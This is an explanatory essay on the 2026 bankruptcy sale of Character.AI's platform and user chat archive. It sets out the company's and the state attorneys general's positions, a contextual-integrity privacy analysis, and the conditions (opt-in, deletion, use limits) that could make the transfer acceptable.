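At a hearing on 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. The court later ordered an appointment, and on 18 November the US Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson. She must report on the privacy problems and propose protections before the company sells anything, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) explains. Her task covers accounts, chats, sensitive personal information, the AI models and the operation of the platform. She had less than three weeks between her appointment and the sale hearing, and the archive holds conversations from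 millions of accounts.

On 20 November, a larger group of attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the proposed sale. They asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder and, at a minimum, to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from any deal. The judge let the bid go ahead, rejecting the first request but leaving the second undecided.

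The auction took place as planned at the start of December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for the original $20 million.

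The court has not yet ruled on either sale. The hearing, first planned for 3 and 4 December, is now set for 7 and 8 December. In *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, Faisal (2026) reported on 6 December that the hearing would decide whether the deals go through. If the judge approves both sales, the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

### The company's case

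Character Technologies disputes that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running, and that the data has to move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not transfer. The company says the buyer is committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards.

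Continuity is a good reason to keep the service running with its chat histories. According to the US Trustee's filing, the service has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend about two hours a day on it. Some companion users fear losing their chats more than they fear the company that stores them. If the platform closed, its users would lose their companions, and if it continued without the chat histories, the characters would have no record of their past conversations.

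The company is also right that some bankruptcy deals are much more clearly sales of data. Smalley mentions that Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train models. Unlike Smirks and Pangs, Google would not be taking over the relationship in which people had shared their information.

Blocking the sale might not protect the chats. If the company couldn't find another buyer or new funding, it might have to close, and its creditors could still ask the court to sell the archive. A buyer that wanted only the data would be a worse recipient than one that wanted to run the app.

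But continuity justifies moving data only for people who still use the service. Someone who tried a character in 2023 and never came back gains nothing when a new owner receives the conversation. Continuity also doesn't justify letting the buyer use the chats for anything besides running the platform. If Smirks and Pangs intends to maintain the present standards, it should be able to accept a court order requiring it to do so.

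### The attorneys general's case

The attorneys general describe the deal as an auction of private conversations. They put the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, including more than 2.1 million that belong to minors. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the sale would include all the chats, with no safeguards for the people who wrote them.

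These figures come from company records that Kentucky cited in its own lawsuit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They count accounts rather than people, so someone with several accounts may be counted more than once, and many accounts may have been idle for years. The figure for minors includes only accounts whose users gave an age under 18, so it misses children who pretended to be adults.

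Along with the chats, each linked to a user's profile, the buyer would receive internet addresses, location-related metadata and the risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. A risk score is an inference that the user may never have seen. A new operator has some reason to want it, because it could help identify people in danger, but an insurer or advertiser could use the same score against the user.

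The attorneys general argue that state law forbids the company to sell users' personal information, especially chats that people wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data. They also point out that nothing in the deal stops the buyer from selling the information again. They want the platform to keep the safeguards required by state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots after the sale. The company has voluntarily restricted what minors can do on the platform, and a new owner could reverse that.

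Duncan (2026) goes too far in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a statement from Oregon's justice department, by asserting that the buyer would have no obligation to honour requests to delete data. The contract may not impose one, but several states' privacy laws give people a right to deletion, and a new owner that runs the app in those states would normally have to comply. The attorneys general themselves argue that these laws continue to apply in bankruptcy. Resale is a more serious danger because users can't send a deletion request to a company they have never heard of. The Consumer Federation of America has warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026).

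The exclusion of minors' accounts, which the company announced after the auction, meets part of the states' minimum demand. It still leaves three groups of children's data unresolved:

- **Children registered as adults.** The exclusion can protect them only if the company has worked out their real age.
- **Adults who joined as children.** The states object to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors. Someone who confided in a character at 15 may be 18 now, with an account that no longer belongs to an under-18 user.
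- **Children whose accounts stay behind.** Leaving an account out of the sale doesn't delete it. The chats would remain with a bankrupt company that no longer runs a platform, and investigators or families with lawsuits might need some of them as evidence.

The sale also includes the AI models. Character.AI states that it trains them on users' interactions, so removing a child's chats from the archive doesn't remove whatever a model learned from them. Jones writes that it remains unclear whether the company still has the chats of Sewell Setzer III and whether it trained models on them. Setzer died by suicide at 14 after an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company and later settled.

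In their filing, the states asked the court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data. They cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models they had built with personal information collected from children under 13 through Kurbo's programme.

Destroying Character.AI's models would be drastic, because the characters that adults talk to depend on them. The FTC orders also followed claims that the companies had obtained the data improperly, and no court has yet found that Character.AI did so. The company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Before the court decides, Thomson or another expert could use these records to find out which models, if any, depend on data that the company had no right to use.

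### Does a change of owner violate privacy?

A contextual integrity analysis starts with the flow of information. Character Technologies is the sender, and Smirks and Pangs is the recipient. The subjects are the users and anyone they discussed, such as the married man's wife. The information includes chats, metadata and risk scores. The transmission principle is sale under a court order, without the users' further consent.

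Under established norms, several of the relationships that companions resemble survive a change of owner. When a doctor sells a practice, the records normally pass to a successor who owes the patients the same confidentiality, and the patients can go elsewhere. The US Video Privacy Protection Act, which strictly limits what a video shop may disclose, allows the shop to pass its records to a new owner. Friendship has no equivalent, because nobody can sell a stranger their place in a friendship, along with everything their friend told them.

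Transferring the chats to a new recipient therefore departs from the terms on which people confided, which creates a presumption against it. But the examples of the doctor and the video shop suggest that a good argument can overturn that presumption. A change of owner is not a violation if the new owner does the same job under the same duties and people have a fair chance to leave.

The November contract doesn't meet that standard. It gives the data to a new recipient and frees whoever holds it from any privacy promise beyond what the law requires. Patients would not have the same confidentiality if their doctor's successor could sell their records. Unless the final terms or the court's order add privacy duties, the transfer would violate the norms under which users confided.

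The last step is to weigh the interests of everyone affected and the purposes of companionship. The sale benefits the creditors and users who want to keep their companions, but not the people whom users talked about. Privacy conditions might lower the price, but the loss would be modest for each person affected. The winning bid comes to about $1.50 per US account for the whole platform, including its brand, apps and models as well as the chats.

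A transfer without conditions could also harm people who have never used Character.AI. Companion companies are often young and unprofitable, so more of them will fail. If people learn that a company's creditors can have their confessions auctioned, they may confide less in any companion, including those whose companies would have kept their chats private.

The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe in March 2025 raised a similar question. State attorneys general opposed the transfer of customers' data there too, in *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025). That June, the court approved a sale to a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, a 23andMe co-founder, which promised to keep the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data. Genetic data also reveals things about relatives who never agreed to share it, much as chats do about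 spouses. The main difference is that 23andMe's customers got a new owner with a known history and stated duties, while Character.AI's users have only the company's description of the buyer's intentions.

### Which conditions would change the answer?

| Condition | What it would achieve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Users must opt in before their chats move | It would give them the choice that at least one chatbot promised | People mentioned in the chats have no say, and users may agree only to keep a companion |
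| The company deletes chats on request, and those of people who don't reply | It would protect people who have left the service | Trained models may retain some of the information |
| The buyer may use old chats only to run the platform | It would rule out advertising, resale and new training without consent | Outsiders can't easily check what happens on the buyer's servers |

Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology made the usual demand, telling Smalley that customers should, at the very least, have to opt into the transfer of their data. The company can ask people when they next open the app, and those who use Character.AI every month would see the question within weeks. If it emailed every account instead, most people would ignore the request, and the opt-in would destroy the platform the company was trying to save. Those who never answer in the app are mostly people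 who no longer use it, and keeping the service running is no reason to move their chats.

This choice wouldn't be entirely free, since a user who refuses would lose the companion. To make refusal a more realistic option, the company should let people download their chats before it deletes them.

Limits on what the new owner may use the chats for matter even more than consent, because they also protect the people users talked about. A rule that the new owner may use the married man's old chats only to continue his conversations would protect both him and his wife. It would also make the deal resemble the sale of a medical practice, in which the successor receives the records to care for the same patients.

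If the court required all three conditions, the transfer would fit users' norms reasonably well. If it could impose only one, the best choice would be the limit on what the chats may be used for, because it would rule out the uses that people object to most. Deletion alone would protect people who have left the service, but not those who stay and keep their chats. An opt-in without that limit would let the new owner use the chats of anyone who clicked "I agree" to keep a companion for any purpose.

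The conditions also have to bind whoever ends up with the data. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, is entitled to buy the platform, and the company's assurances about its chosen buyer don't cover Immersive. Smirks and Pangs belongs to a venture fund, and such funds usually sell their investments eventually. A promise that applied only to the first buyer could lapse at the next sale, and there might be no bankruptcy judge or ombudsman to review that sale.
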